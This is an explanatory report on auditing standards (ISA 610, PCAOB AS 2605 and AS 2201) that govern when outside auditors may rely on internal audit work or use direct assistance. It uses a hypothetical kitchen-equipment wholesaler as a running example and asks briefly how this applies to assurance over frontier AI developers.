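# When Outside Auditors and Government AI Evaluators Can Rely on a Company's Internal Audit

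## Internal auditors, outside auditors and what it means to rely on another's audit

Most large organisations have an internal audit function, a unit that examines how the organisation governs itself, manages its risks and runs its controls, and reports its findings to the board of directors. (A control is a procedure that prevents or detects errors or harm, such as a rule that two people must approve every large payment.) Outsiders also check the organisation for their own purposes. For example, an accounting firm gives an opinion on the accounts, and a regulator decides whether the organisation obeys the law. The internal auditors have often already looked at much of what these outsiders want to know.

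In auditing, reliance means that an outsider uses another party's completed checks as evidence and therefore does less checking itself, but remains fully responsible for the conclusion. Financial auditors have detailed rules on when they may rely on a client's internal audit. Bank supervisors, medicines regulators, defence contract auditors and certification bodies face similar decisions about reliance, and people who assess AI companies have more recently begun to face them too.

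### The internal audit function

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) date internal audit as a discipline to the 1930s and describe it as standard today in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. An internal auditor may test whether a control operates, trace transactions through the company's systems, look for fraud or review whether a department complies with a law. The head of the function, called the chief audit executive, assesses the organisation's risks at least once a year and uses that assessment to draw up an audit plan, which the board approves.

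Under the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, the internal audit function answers to the board for its work. Its head, the chief audit executive, usually reports to a senior manager for administrative purposes, preferably the chief executive. The board has a say in hiring and dismissing the chief audit executive and can meet that person without managers present. This arrangement exists because managers can weaken an audit by handing over records late, cutting the budget until the plan is unworkable, or pressing the auditors to change a finding. Sometimes the reporting line itself is the problem, as in the IIA's example of a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and has to audit the treasury department, which reports to the same officer.

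Internal audit is usually distinguished from an organisation's other checkers by the three lines model, which the IIA (2020) announced as an update of the "three lines of defense". The first line consists of the operating teams, who deliver the product or service and manage its risks. The second line consists of specialists in risk, compliance, information security or quality, who advise the operating teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal audit is the third line. It takes no management decisions, and it does not give assurance (an evidence-based statement, for someone else's use, that a claim is true or a control works) on any activity that it runs or has recently run. The IIA describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge are part of how managers reach decisions. Outsiders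 can easily mistake a compliance team for internal audit, since both check other people's work and both may report to the board.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes auditing standards for the accounting profession worldwide, makes much the same distinction in *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). Under this standard, a check counts as internal audit only if it comes from an objective and competent function with a systematic method and quality control. When operating staff carry out a similar check, the external auditor tests it like any other control. Whether a team qualifies does not depend on its name, and an outside contractor that performs internal audit can also qualify.

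### Who the outsiders are

The outsiders differ in what they produce and in how much they can demand. An external financial auditor is an independent accounting firm that gives an opinion on an organisation's accounts. A certification body audits organisations against a published standard, such as one for information security, and certifies those that meet it. A regulator enforces the law and can usually inspect premises, require documents and impose penalties.

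Two more kinds of organisation evaluate AI models. Government AI evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are public bodies that test models for dangerous capabilities. Private AI assessors do similar work by agreement with the company that built the model. Gomez and colleagues name METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities; Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and deception; and Irregular, which measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

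A regulator that doubts an internal audit report can investigate for itself, but an assessor who is there at the company's invitation can look only where the company allows. The invited assessor may therefore have more reason than a regulator to rely on the internal auditors' work, and less ability to check it.

### Five relationships in one warehouse

Suppose a wholesaler of kitchen equipment keeps its stock in one large warehouse. Its accounts for 31 December depend on how many pallets the warehouse holds and what they are worth. The wholesaler has two internal auditors, and an accounting firm must give an opinion on the accounts. The firm can deal with the internal auditors in five ways, all of which people loosely call "relying on internal audit".

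The firm can use what the internal auditors tell it simply to plan its own work. In October it asks them what they have found, and they mention that the handheld scanners in one aisle have misread labels since the spring. The firm plans to count more of the stock in that aisle, because the stock figure is most likely to be wrong there. The conversation doesn't replace any of the firm's own counting. International standards require this kind of conversation at any client with an internal audit function, even if the firm doesn't plan to use the internal auditors' work.

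The two sides can also coordinate their timetables, with the internal auditors visiting in September and the firm at the year's end, so that the warehouse does not close twice in the same week. The IAASB suggests that they discuss sample sizes and documentation as well as dates. Coordination alone does not reduce the amount the firm has to examine, and the IIA treats it separately from reliance. It requires a chief audit executive to coordinate with the organisation's other providers of assurance, but only to consider relying on their work. The firm can easily start relying on the internal auditors without noticing. If it skips an aisle because they covered it in September, it is relying on them, whether or not anyone writes that down.

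Suppose an outside audit firm relies, in the strict sense, on internal auditors' work on a stock count. In September, the internal auditors watched the warehouse staff count the stock and counted 200 pallets themselves. The firm would otherwise count 300 pallets in December. It first checks that the internal auditors are competent and objective enough and that their method is sound. It then reads their report and working papers, repeats their count on 30 pallets and, finding the same results, counts only another 100. Many of the September pallets will have left the warehouse by December, so the firm may examine enough similar pallets instead. These are hypothetical numbers, and the IAASB sets no ratio. It lists observing stock counts among the work that an external auditor can use, and it describes such use as "partial substitution" for evidence the auditor would have gathered directly. It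 also requires some reperformance, which means repeating a sample of the other party's tests to see whether the results are the same.

In direct assistance, internal auditors help carry out the outside firm's own test. On 31 December the firm has three people for forty aisles, so it borrows the two internal auditors for the day. They count the aisles the firm assigns, using its method, and give their sheets to its supervisor, who rechecks some of the entries against the shelves. The firm controls this test throughout, unlike the September count, which the internal auditors planned and finished on their own. The IAASB requires the wholesaler to agree in writing, before the count, that it will not interfere. Some countries restrict or forbid direct assistance.

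ISA 610 does not allow the external auditor to delegate its judgement to the internal auditors. Sixty of the wholesaler's pallets hold a model of oven that the manufacturer has discontinued, and the internal auditors think the ovens will sell for half of what they cost. Counting the ovens takes little judgement, but deciding what they are worth takes a good deal, and the answer changes the wholesaler's profit. If the audit firm adopts the figure because the internal auditors believe it, the firm has delegated that judgement. The external auditor must make all the significant judgements, including whether the tests were sufficient and whether the important estimates are sound, and it remains solely responsible for the opinion however much of other people's work it has used. The IAASB illustrates the limit, for internal auditors on loan to the external auditor, with unpaid customer bills. An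 internal auditor may check how old the bills are, but the external auditor must evaluate whether the company has set enough aside for the ones that customers will never pay.

### Independence and objectivity

The IIA and the IAASB use "independent" in different senses. The IIA defines internal auditing as an "independent, objective" service, meaning that nothing in the function's position impairs its ability to work without bias. Distance from management is the main safeguard of this independence. The IAASB states that internal auditors are not independent of the organisation they work for, because it means the independence from the whole organisation that an outside auditor must have and no employee can have. The wholesaler's internal auditors can therefore be independent of the warehouse manager but not of the wholesaler. An outsider needs the stricter kind of independence because pressure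 on the audit may come from the company as a whole.

Objectivity is a quality of the person doing the work. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024), which prints the current definitions beside those of 2017, defines it as an unbiased mental attitude. The 2017 definition also required internal auditors not to subordinate their judgement on audit matters to others, but the current one omits that sentence. The IAASB has kept a similar idea in the definition external auditors use when assessing internal auditors, which describes objectivity as the ability to work without letting bias, conflicts of interest or the undue influence of others override professional judgement.

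An auditor can be objective without being independent, and vice versa. An internal auditor on the wholesaler's payroll may report a stock shortage that costs the finance director a bonus. A partner in the accounting firm, with no tie to the wholesaler except the audit fee, may let a doubtful figure through for fear of losing that fee. But the Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, holds that objectivity is difficult to maintain without independence and that independence is ineffective without objectivity.

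Outsiders could never rely on internal audit work if they required full independence. Objectivity comes in degrees, so they assess how objective the internal auditors are likely to be. They can't observe objectivity directly, so they look at what protects it, such as who appoints the chief audit executive and whether managers can stop a report from reaching the board.

### What each side has that the other lacks

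The internal auditors' chief advantage is that they are there all year. An internal audit function should have unrestricted access to people, records and data, and its regular contact with managers helps it know the organisation better than a visiting team can. Gomez and colleagues say this could provide deeper and more continuous assurance than most outside mechanisms, though they add that a company may outsource some or all of the function. Some evidence can also be collected only at the time, so the accounting firm that counts pallets in December cannot observe how the staff handled the scanners in May.

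Outside auditors are more independent of a company than its internal auditors. An internal auditor who finds less stock than the records show has to report bad news about their own employer, so a bank that lends against the accounts has reason to want an outside check. But checking everything twice is expensive. The company pays two sets of auditors, its staff answer the same questions again, and the warehouse stands idle for a second count. According to the IIA's *Global Practice Guide* (2025), coordination among assurance providers often saves effort and improves the coverage of risks. This is plausible, although the IIA represents internal auditors, who gain when others use their work.

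Reliance also has drawbacks. The outsider must assess the internal auditors, read what they wrote and repeat some of their work, and for a small warehouse it would be quicker to count every pallet. ISA 610 does not require an external auditor to use internal audit work. The larger danger is that the outsider does too little checking of its own. If an accounting firm reads the September report, recounts nothing and copies out the conclusion, it signs off without adding any evidence, and the bank does not get the second opinion it wanted. The IAASB framed its requirements to prevent "over or undue use" of internal auditors' work.

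Internal auditors sometimes take such caution as an insult. Radical Compliance's *Why Internal Auditors Are Annoyed* (2023) covers a dispute of this kind with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of listed companies' auditors, and raises the question of why companies have internal auditors at all if outsiders may not trust them with such tasks. One answer is that internal auditors work for the board first. A board that learns about faulty scanners in May has benefited from its internal auditors even if the accounting firm recounts every pallet in December. The IIA goes further in its comments on the PCAOB's standard, claiming that a direct line to the governing body leaves internal audit "uniquely equipped" to evaluate controls objectively. That line does protect internal auditors from managers, but it helps much less when the board itself would prefer a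 flattering result.

### The question for AI developers

When Gomez and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, outside assurance about the companies building the most advanced AI models was largely limited to technical matters, such as tests of particular models and certificates for information security. They found little evidence that it covered company-wide governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks, and it largely left out the use of powerful models inside a company before release. An internal audit function could examine all of these. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires its signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage the most serious risks, but lets them decide who does the work. If a developer sets up an internal audit function, could an outside auditor, a private assessor or a government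 evaluator use its finished work as evidence and do less testing of its own? That depends partly on whether the people who now test models inside these companies resemble internal auditors or are closer to managers checking their own operations. It also depends on whether an outsider could repeat enough of their tests when the models may have changed since, and on what that outsider would need to know about the auditors' skill and who can dismiss them.

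## Financial statement audits: the tests in ISA 610 and PCAOB AS 2605

Outside the United States, many financial auditors follow ISA 610, which the IAASB revised in 2013. Auditors of US listed companies follow the PCAOB's AS 2605. Under either standard, an accounting firm that wants to rely on internal audit has to decide whether the work is good enough, how much of it to use, and how much to repeat.

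### Checks that do not count as internal audit

The firm must first decide whether the work it is looking at is internal audit. Suppose an accounts supervisor at the kitchen equipment wholesaler rechecks twenty supplier invoices against the orders and delivery notes every Friday. An internal auditor might do the same test, but the supervisor runs the department that pays the invoices, so under ISA 610 the Friday check is one of the company's controls. The firm can't treat the supervisor's twenty results as audit tests, but if it finds evidence that the supervisor does the check each week and corrects the errors, it has reason to think the invoices are less likely to be wrong.

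The IAASB says that people with operating or managerial duties ordinarily face threats to their objectivity that prevent them from being treated as part of the internal audit function. It takes the same view of an owner who personally monitors the books.

If the accounting firm itself sells internal audit services to the client, its audit team may accept the results without the scepticism it would show towards outsiders' work. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and their international code of ethics prohibits such services in some circumstances and requires safeguards in others.

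### Objectivity, competence and method

Once the firm knows it is dealing with an internal audit function, it evaluates how well the function's position and policies support the internal auditors' objectivity, how competent the function is, and whether it takes a systematic and disciplined approach that includes quality control. If the function fails any of these tests, the firm may not use any of its work.

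To assess objectivity, the firm looks at whether internal audit reports to the board or to an officer with enough authority, and, if it reports to management, whether it can go directly to the board. The firm also checks whether the internal auditors have operating duties, whether the board oversees decisions about their employment and pay, and whether a professional body or the company's own policies bind them to rules on objectivity. Finally, it considers whether anyone restricts what they may tell the firm, which is a particular problem because the firm can't know what is being withheld.

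A weakness on one factor often doesn't disqualify the internal audit function. The IAASB treats reporting to management as a significant threat to objectivity, but accepts that other safeguards can together reduce it to an acceptable level. The wholesaler's chief audit executive might report to the finance director and still pass, if the board sets the audit executive's pay and regularly hears the findings in private.

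Competence means the knowledge and skill of the function as a whole. The firm considers whether the function has enough people for the size of the company, how it hires, trains and assigns them, and whether they have experience and qualifications in auditing. The internal auditors also need to know the accounting rules the company reports under, so a team that is excellent at testing warehouse safety could be of no use to a financial auditor.

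To judge the internal auditors' method, the outside firm looks for written procedures on assessing risks, planning tests, keeping records and reporting. A small internal audit function needs less paperwork than a large one. Quality control might include periodic outside assessments.

Competence can't make up for a lack of objectivity, or the reverse. Suppose the wholesaler hires a former partner of a large accounting firm to run internal audit, but the finance director sets her bonus and decides which of her reports the board sees. Her skill doesn't make her objective. The work of an honest beginner who answers only to the board may be equally unusable because the beginner lacks competence. Above the minimum, the IAASB describes both qualities as matters of degree, so the outside auditor can use more of a better internal audit function's work, and in more areas.

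### How much of the work the firm may use

Good internal audit work can still be irrelevant to the accounts. If the wholesaler's internal auditors have been finding shorter delivery routes, for example, their work gives the firm almost no evidence about whether the accounts are right. The IAASB's examples of work the firm can use include testing whether controls operate, tracing transactions through the accounting system, testing compliance with regulations, and directly testing figures that need little judgement. In some circumstances the firm can also use internal audit's reviews of subsidiaries too small to be significant to the group.

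Four factors reduce how much of the relevant work the firm may use:

- more judgement in planning the tests or evaluating the evidence;
- a higher risk of material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter to readers of the accounts;
- weaker support for the internal auditors' objectivity;
- lower competence.

Objectivity and competence are therefore both minimum requirements and factors in deciding how much of the work to use. The level of risk also limits how much the firm can use. For risks that auditors label "significant" because they need special attention, the firm may use internal audit work only on procedures that involve limited judgement. Even for other risks assessed as above low, the IAASB considers it unlikely that the internal auditors' work alone will be enough.

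ISA 610 then requires the firm to consider these decisions together and evaluate whether it would still be sufficiently involved in the audit. The firm might reasonably use internal audit's work on purchases, payroll, stock and the branch offices, but its own staff would then have examined very little of the company. The IAASB sets no percentage for this test. The requirement follows from the firm's sole responsibility for the opinion, because the firm needs to have seen enough for itself to form one. The firm must also tell the board how it plans to use internal audit's work, so the directors have a chance to object.

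### Testing what the internal auditors did

The firm next discusses its plans with the internal auditors and reads the reports it intends to use. It must test their work as a whole, including whether they planned, supervised and documented it properly, gathered enough evidence, and drew conclusions that follow from that evidence. The report must also match the results in the working papers. For example, an internal auditor may have recorded nine missing approvals there but written "minor exceptions" in the report to the board.

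The firm can find this out by questioning the internal auditors, watching them work, reading their working papers and reperforming some of their tests. The IAASB considers reperformance more persuasive than the other methods but does not require it in every area of their work that the firm uses. It expects firms to concentrate it on areas where the internal auditors exercised more judgement and where the risk is higher.

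The same four factors determine how much of this testing the firm does. If the internal audit function is weaker, the firm may use less of its work and must test the part it does use more thoroughly. At some point, reliance takes more effort than it saves. If the test results are poor, the firm has to reconsider its earlier conclusions about objectivity, competence and method, and may have to stop using the work. The firm documents its evaluation, what work it used and why, and the tests it carried out.

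### An invoice test and a brand valuation

Two hypothetical examples show how much the results can differ within one company. Suppose the wholesaler paid 12,000 supplier invoices during the year. Its internal auditors picked 150 at random, compared each with the order and the delivery note, checked that an authorised person had approved the payment, and found one error. The audit firm rates the risk as low. Checking the invoices takes little judgement, because the documents either agree or they don't. The chief audit executive reports to the board, the staff have auditing qualifications and the working papers are in order.

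The firm had planned to test 100 invoices itself. Instead, it repeats 25 of the internal auditors' tests, gets the same results, and tests another 30 invoices that they had not tested. This reduces its own testing from 100 invoices to 55, though it also spends time evaluating the internal audit function.

Now suppose the wholesaler owns a brand of ovens that stands in its accounts at £15 million. If the brand is worth less than that, the company must record a loss. The managers expect it to earn £1 million next year and 2% more each year after that. A standard formula values such an income as

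value = next year's income ÷ (discount rate − growth rate),

where the discount rate is the annual return that an investor would want for taking the risk. At a discount rate of 8%, the brand is worth 1 ÷ 0.06, or about £16.7 million, and there is no loss. At 10% it is worth 1 ÷ 0.08, or £12.5 million, and the company loses £2.5 million. The internal auditors reviewed the calculation in the summer and concluded that 8% was reasonable.

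If the firm treats the valuation as a significant risk, it can use only the parts of that review that involve limited judgement, such as any checks that the past sales in the calculation match the ledger and that the spreadsheet divides correctly. The firm must decide for itself whether 8% and 2% are reasonable, however skilled the internal auditors are at valuation, just as it must decide what the discontinued ovens are worth.

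### What reperformance can show

ISA 610 requires only "some" reperformance, so it helps to know what a given number of repeated tests can achieve. Suppose the internal auditors have recorded a large number of test results and one in ten is wrong, perhaps because somebody ticked "approved" without opening the approval record. The firm repeats n tests chosen at random. Each has a 90% chance of being sound, so the probability that the firm catches at least one wrong result is

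1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If 10% of the internal auditors' tests are faulty, an outside firm that repeats 10 tests has a 65% chance of catching at least one faulty test, and a firm that repeats 25 has a 93% chance. Finding no faults in ten repeated tests therefore gives only limited reassurance, because work this bad would produce that result about one time in three.

Rarer errors are much harder to catch. If 2% of the results are wrong, repeating 25 tests finds an error only about 40% of the time, and the firm would have to repeat about 150 to reach 95%. A modest amount of reperformance can expose widespread carelessness or invented results, but it will usually miss an occasional slip. That may be acceptable for simple invoices, where such a slip rarely changes the accounts.

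The calculation assumes that the firm chooses at random, that the internal auditors can't guess which tests it will repeat, and that repeating a test always reveals whether the original result was wrong. If errors cluster in the riskier areas, the firm is more likely to find one by concentrating on those areas.

Repeating the same tests also can't show whether the internal auditors chose a fair sample. They may have avoided invoices from one supplier because its paperwork is disorganized, or because a director's brother owns it. The firm would still get the same result from every test it repeated. Testing new invoices is a better way to detect this. If the firm had found three errors among its 30 new invoices, against one among the internal auditors' 150, it would have had good reason to be suspicious. If both groups had sampled the same invoices at random, the probability of three or more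 of the four errors falling in the firm's smaller sample would be less than 2%.

This arithmetic is little help with the brand. If the firm redoes the valuation and prefers a discount rate of 9%, the brand is worth about £14.3 million and the wholesaler has a loss to record. But the firm has then reached a different judgement, not found an error as it does with a missing approval. It would have had to make that judgement anyway.

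### How AS 2605 differs

AS 2605 is older than ISA 610. It began as an American standard for audits of periods ending after 15 December 1991, and the PCAOB adopted it in 2003 as one of its interim standards. The PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Internal Audit Function* contains the text under its earlier number, AU 322. The board has since amended the paragraphs on sole responsibility, low-risk items and direct assistance, and it lists a version for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. In a letter to the PCAOB, the IIA (2026) describes the standard as largely unchanged since 2003.

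American auditors assess competence and objectivity, but AS 2605 has no separate third test of method. It lists audit procedures, supervision and the quality of working papers among the factors for competence, along with education, experience and professional certificates. In many cases the difference won't matter, because poor records count against an internal audit function under both standards. It could matter for a team of highly qualified people who work without a consistent method. ISA 610 bars the outside auditor from using their work for that reason alone, whereas an American auditor weighs the lack of method against the team's qualifications. The American auditor must still evaluate the work itself, including its audit programmes and working papers, and may find the defect then.

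On objectivity, the PCAOB is more specific than the IAASB in one respect, because it asks whether the company forbids internal auditors to audit areas where their relatives hold important jobs, where they recently worked, or where they will work next. An internal auditor who expects to join the treasury department soon, for example, has a reason to audit it leniently. The IAASB also mentions family ties and links to a department, but for internal auditors who give direct assistance to the external auditor.

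How far the American auditor can use internal audit's work depends on the size of the amounts, the risk of misstatement and how subjective the evidence is. Where an amount is material and either the risk or the subjectivity is high, the auditor must still test the item directly. The PCAOB's examples include valuations that rest on significant estimates, dealings with related parties, and uncertain liabilities such as the outcome of a lawsuit. The oven brand would fall under this rule, so the firm would again have to do its own work on the discount rate. The firm could probably make the same saving on the invoices as under ISA 610.

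Under AS 2605, the outside auditor must also test some of the internal auditors' work and compare the results. It can do this by repeating their tests or by testing similar items they didn't examine. ISA 610 accepts similar items as reperformance only where the firm can't examine the original ones again. Repeating the original tests is the better way to check whether the internal auditors recorded their results truthfully. A firm that also doubts how they chose their sample has reason to test some similar items too, since those are a better check on the selection.

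### Using the work of people outside internal audit

Many US listed companies also need their auditor's opinion on whether their internal controls over financial reporting are effective. For this audit, the PCAOB's *AS 2201* allows auditors to use the work of other company staff as well as internal auditors, and of outside parties who work under the direction of management or the board's audit committee.

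Suppose the wholesaler is listed in New York and has a compliance officer who tests every quarter whether former employees can still log in to the payment system. The officer belongs to the second line and reports to management. Under ISA 610, these tests would normally count as a control, like the supervisor's Friday check. Under AS 2201, the auditor may use them as evidence of whether the company's access controls work, and so do less of its own testing.

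The auditor must first assess the officer's competence and objectivity, on the same principles as for an internal auditor. The PCAOB bars auditors from using the work of anyone who is low on either quality. It expects people whose core function is testing or compliance to be more competent and objective than other staff. The accounts supervisor would probably fail on objectivity, since she would be assessing a process that she runs. Here too, the auditor must do more of the testing personally when the control is riskier.

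A person's department therefore matters less under AS 2201 than under ISA 610. This could benefit organisations whose best testers work outside internal audit, which may well include AI developers. But the PCAOB wrote the rule only for evidence about financial controls, in a setting where the auditor is already examining the company's controls in detail.

### The 2026 request to modernise AS 2605

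In June 2026 the PCAOB invited comments on which standards it should work on next. According to the IIA, the potential focus areas that the board identified did not include the use of internal auditors. In a letter of 7 August, the IIA urged the board to add the topic and to prioritize AS 2605 among its remaining interim standards.

The IIA's main argument is that internal audit's professional standards have changed since the PCAOB adopted AS 2605. The Global Internal Audit Standards replaced the earlier framework in January 2025. The letter also points to the cost of duplicated work, citing a 2025 KPMG study in which most respondents spent more than 60% of their internal audit hours on compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that requires companies to assess their financial controls. The IIA argues that giving external auditors clearer criteria for using this work would lower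 companies' costs without reducing investor protection. It adds that many of the largest accounting firms base their methods on the international auditing standards, so differences between AS 2605 and ISA 610 lead to inconsistent practice within a firm.

The IIA wants four changes. External auditors would have to judge an internal audit function's competence and objectivity by whether it conforms to the Global Internal Audit Standards. They could use an external quality assessment under those standards as a basis for this evaluation. The objectivity criteria would reflect the chief audit executive's direct reporting line to the board. The PCAOB would name certificates such as the IIA's own Certified Internal Auditor among the signs of competence.

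The PCAOB's existing text already allows some of this. It lets auditors use professional internal auditing standards as criteria, tells them to consider a recent external quality review if there is one, and counts professional certification towards competence. The larger change would be to require auditors to measure internal audit by its conformance with the IIA's standards. An external auditor could then apply the same test at every client and explain its decisions to inspectors more easily.

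But conformance is weak evidence about a particular audit. The IIA's *PCAOB Auditing Standard 2605*, an earlier paper with line-by-line amendments, notes that an internal audit function needs an external quality assessment only once every five years, and that a self-assessment is enough if an outsider evaluates it. The wholesaler could pass in 2026 and lose both of its internal auditors in 2027. A certificate also wouldn't show that an internal auditor's sister runs the purchasing department. The IIA has an interest in the outcome too, since it writes the standards and awards the certificate it wants the PCAOB to recognise.

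The IIA seems to have moved some way towards this view. Its earlier paper proposed that external auditors should ordinarily "ensure" that the internal audit function had passed an external assessment, while its 2026 letter treats the assessment as something they may use. The IIA still wants conformance to be the benchmark, but ISA 610, which it recommends to the PCAOB as a model, does not require it. The IAASB counts membership of a professional body as one factor among several and accepts company policies that achieve the same objectives.

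The letter also criticises AS 2605 for lacking a framework for judging evidence that internal auditors produce with data analytics or AI tools. Copying ISA 610 would not fill that gap, because its criteria do not cover them either.

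## Direct assistance: internal auditors working under the external auditor

In direct assistance, the accounting firm picks the items, writes the instructions and keeps the results as part of its own audit. The company's employees only carry out the instructions, as in the count on 31 December. The invoice test was not direct assistance, because the wholesaler's internal auditors planned it themselves and the firm assessed it only afterwards.

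The external audit firm supplies the method, so it doesn't have to assess whether internal audit has a good one. The IAASB instead requires the firm to assess the individual internal auditors it wants to use. Even a strong internal audit function may include someone who shouldn't help with a particular test.

### Who may help, and with what

Before using an internal auditor, the firm evaluates whether that person is competent to do the task and whether anything threatens their objectivity. It must ask them about their interests and relationships. Having relatives or friends in the department being tested may threaten their objectivity, as may a large financial interest in the company beyond normal pay. If the threat is significant, or the person lacks the skill, the firm cannot use them. Suppose one of the wholesaler's internal auditors is married to the warehouse manager. The firm could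 not reasonably ask her to count his stock, but it might still use her to check supplier invoices.

Even a suitable internal auditor may not do any of the following for the firm:

- procedures that involve significant audit judgements;
- procedures on higher risks, if they need more than limited judgement;
- procedures on work that the internal auditors were involved in and that their function has reported, or will report, to management or the board;
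- anything to do with the firm's decisions about internal audit, such as how much of its work to use.

The last two rules prevent people from reviewing their own work. Suppose two internal auditors counted the stock in ten aisles in September and told the board that the records were accurate. The external audit firm can use that count as finished work if it passes the usual tests. But if the firm sends the same two people to recheck those aisles in December, they have a reason to confirm their earlier result. On a natural reading of ISA 610, the firm has to send someone else.

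The IAASB's guidance also keeps internal auditors out of the audit team's discussion of fraud risks, although the firm may ask them what they know about fraud. They shouldn't choose the firm's surprise tests or control its confirmation requests, such as letters asking customers how much they owe. If a customer's figure differs from the one in the accounts, an internal auditor may collect the documents needed to explain the difference.

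### Agreements and supervision

The firm needs two written agreements before the work starts. An authorised representative of the company agrees that the internal auditors may follow the firm's instructions and that the company will not intervene. The internal auditors agree to keep specific matters confidential, as the firm instructs, and to tell the firm about any threat to their objectivity. An internal auditor who knows that the firm will count aisle 12 tomorrow could spoil the test by telling the warehouse manager tonight. An internal auditor who had no conflict of interest in October may have one by December, perhaps because the warehouse has offered them a job.

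The firm then directs, supervises and reviews the work, generally more closely than it would for its own staff, because the internal auditors are not independent of the company. The reviewer must check some of the work against the underlying evidence, such as the approval record for an invoice. The firm must also watch for signs that it misjudged an internal auditor's objectivity or competence. It keeps the internal auditors' working papers and records who reviewed them and when.

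The firm must also tell the board how much direct assistance it plans to use, so that both can agree the amount is not excessive. When the firm considers whether it is sufficiently involved in the audit, it must count this assistance together with the finished internal audit work it uses.

The American rule, paragraph .27 of the PCAOB's AS 2605, is much shorter. The version adopted in 2003, which the PCAOB has since amended, let the external auditor ask internal auditors to help understand the company's controls, test them or test figures in the accounts. The external auditor had to assess the internal auditors' competence and objectivity, and supervise, review, evaluate and test their work "to the extent appropriate in the circumstances". The external auditor also had to explain the purpose of the tests and ask them to report any significant accounting or auditing issues they found.

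That paragraph did not require written agreements or list forbidden tasks. The limits came from the general rules on risk and judgement, which also apply to finished work. An American firm could set up much the same arrangement as under ISA 610, but the standard left more of the safeguards to the firm's judgement. For example, no specific rule stopped the firm from sending internal auditors back to an area they had already reported on, though it might have decided against this when it assessed their objectivity.

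### The definition of the audit team

The IAASB finished its deliberations on direct assistance in December 2011 but delayed issuing the rules because of what *Using the Work of Internal Auditors* calls a "perceived inconsistency" with the accounting profession's international code of ethics. Members of an audit team have to be independent of the client, and an internal auditor who tests invoices for the accounting firm looks much like a member of its team.

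In February 2012, the ethics board responsible for the code proposed redefining "engagement team" to exclude a client's internal auditors who provide direct assistance, as long as the external auditor complies with ISA 610. The IAASB then approved its own rules in February 2013. The new definition removed the contradiction between the two sets of rules, but it did not make the internal auditors any more independent. National regulators still had to decide whether to let a company's employees do part of its external audit.

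### Why countries disagree

The UK had allowed direct assistance in some circumstances, with safeguards, and in 2012 its audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), proposed to keep allowing it. But in February 2013 the FRC announced that it would ban the practice because putting internal audit staff on the audit team was contrary to the principle of independence (FRC, 2013). Nick Land, an FRC board member, said that shareholders generally expected external auditors to be seen to be free from threats to their independence, and that direct assistance meant accepting lower standards for some of the team.

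In June the FRC set the ban to begin with audits of periods ending on or after 15 June 2014. It had proposed a date three months earlier, but some firms had already planned audits that used internal auditors. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 610 (Revised June 2013)* (2013), the ban also covers the work of any other auditor, including one overseas, that the auditor of a group of companies relies on. If the wholesaler has a subsidiary in Ohio, its British auditor can't rely on tests that the subsidiary's auditor used internal auditors to perform, even though American rules allow this. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA (2022), has the same prohibition in its version of the standard.

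Australia banned direct assistance in November 2013, for financial periods starting on or after 1 January 2014. The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) gives the reason as "to preserve auditor independence". Both the AUASB and the FRC point out that a ban does not conflict with ISA 610, since the international rules on direct assistance don't apply where a country prohibits it. An audit can therefore comply with ISA 610 whether or not the company's employees did some of the testing.

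South Africa's Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA) decided in February 2014 to ban direct assistance and reversed the decision on 27 May. In *The use of direct assistance by internal audit to an external auditor* (2014), the IRBA says that it reconsidered after wider consultation on how often and how extensively auditors used direct assistance. It also considered the new definition of the engagement team, which South Africa had added to its own code in March. That code already barred an audit firm from selling outsourced internal audit services to a company whose accounts it audits. The IRBA did not explain in the notice why it had first wanted a ban or which consideration changed its mind. It said that its inspectors would check whether firms that used direct assistance had followed ISA 610, and it reminded firms that other countries might forbid the practice.

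The United States permits direct assistance in audits of both listed and private companies. The PCAOB's AS 2605, which covers listed companies, permits it without giving reasons. Auditors of private companies follow the separate standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA's *Using the Work of Internal Auditors* describes direct assistance as the IAASB does, as work under the external auditor's direction, supervision and review. Direct assistance was already part of the American standard in the early 1990s, long before the international debate.

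The UK has kept its ban on direct assistance. In November 2025, the FRC's *Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment* (2025) confirmed the ban for financial audits and extended it to a new voluntary standard for checking companies' sustainability reports. The ban was the only change the FRC made to the international version of that standard. The FRC argued that internal audit is not independent of the company and that direct assistance might reduce the confidence that outside assurance gives the market.

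### Whether supervision can replace independence

If the wholesaler's employees do some of the accounting firm's checking, then however the ethics code classifies them, the firm's opinion depends partly on people whose pay and promotions the wholesaler controls.

The best reply comes from the Chartered Institute of Public Finance and Accountancy (CIPFA), a professional body for public sector accountants. Its *Further consultation on timing of prohibiting the use of internal auditors* (2013) argued that direct assistance is not much riskier than other evidence that auditors already take from a company, such as internal audit's finished work and the work of experts hired by management. CIPFA said that the audit firm reduces the risk by giving internal auditors only the less complex tests and reviewing the results. It accepted that this review might cost more than reviewing the work of the firm's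 own staff, but considered the extra cost a matter for the firm to weigh.

CIPFA's comparison with finished work makes the FRC's ban on direct assistance harder to defend. A British firm may use a stock count that the internal auditors planned and carried out in September with nobody from the firm present, but it may not have the same people count stock in December alongside one of its own supervisors. Judged only on the quality of the evidence, the December count would often be safer to use. One possible defence is that the firm knows the September count is the company's evidence and tests it accordingly, whereas the December count goes into the file as the firm's own. A supervisor who has spent the day working with the internal auditors may also be less suspicious of their figures.

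Supervision can catch false entries, but the firm may have to recheck a lot of them. Suppose an internal auditor inflates 5 of 200 entries on a count sheet. A supervisor who rechecks 20 entries at random has about a 41% chance of finding at least one false entry. Rechecking 60 raises the chance to about 84%, but the firm then has to recount 30% of the entries itself.

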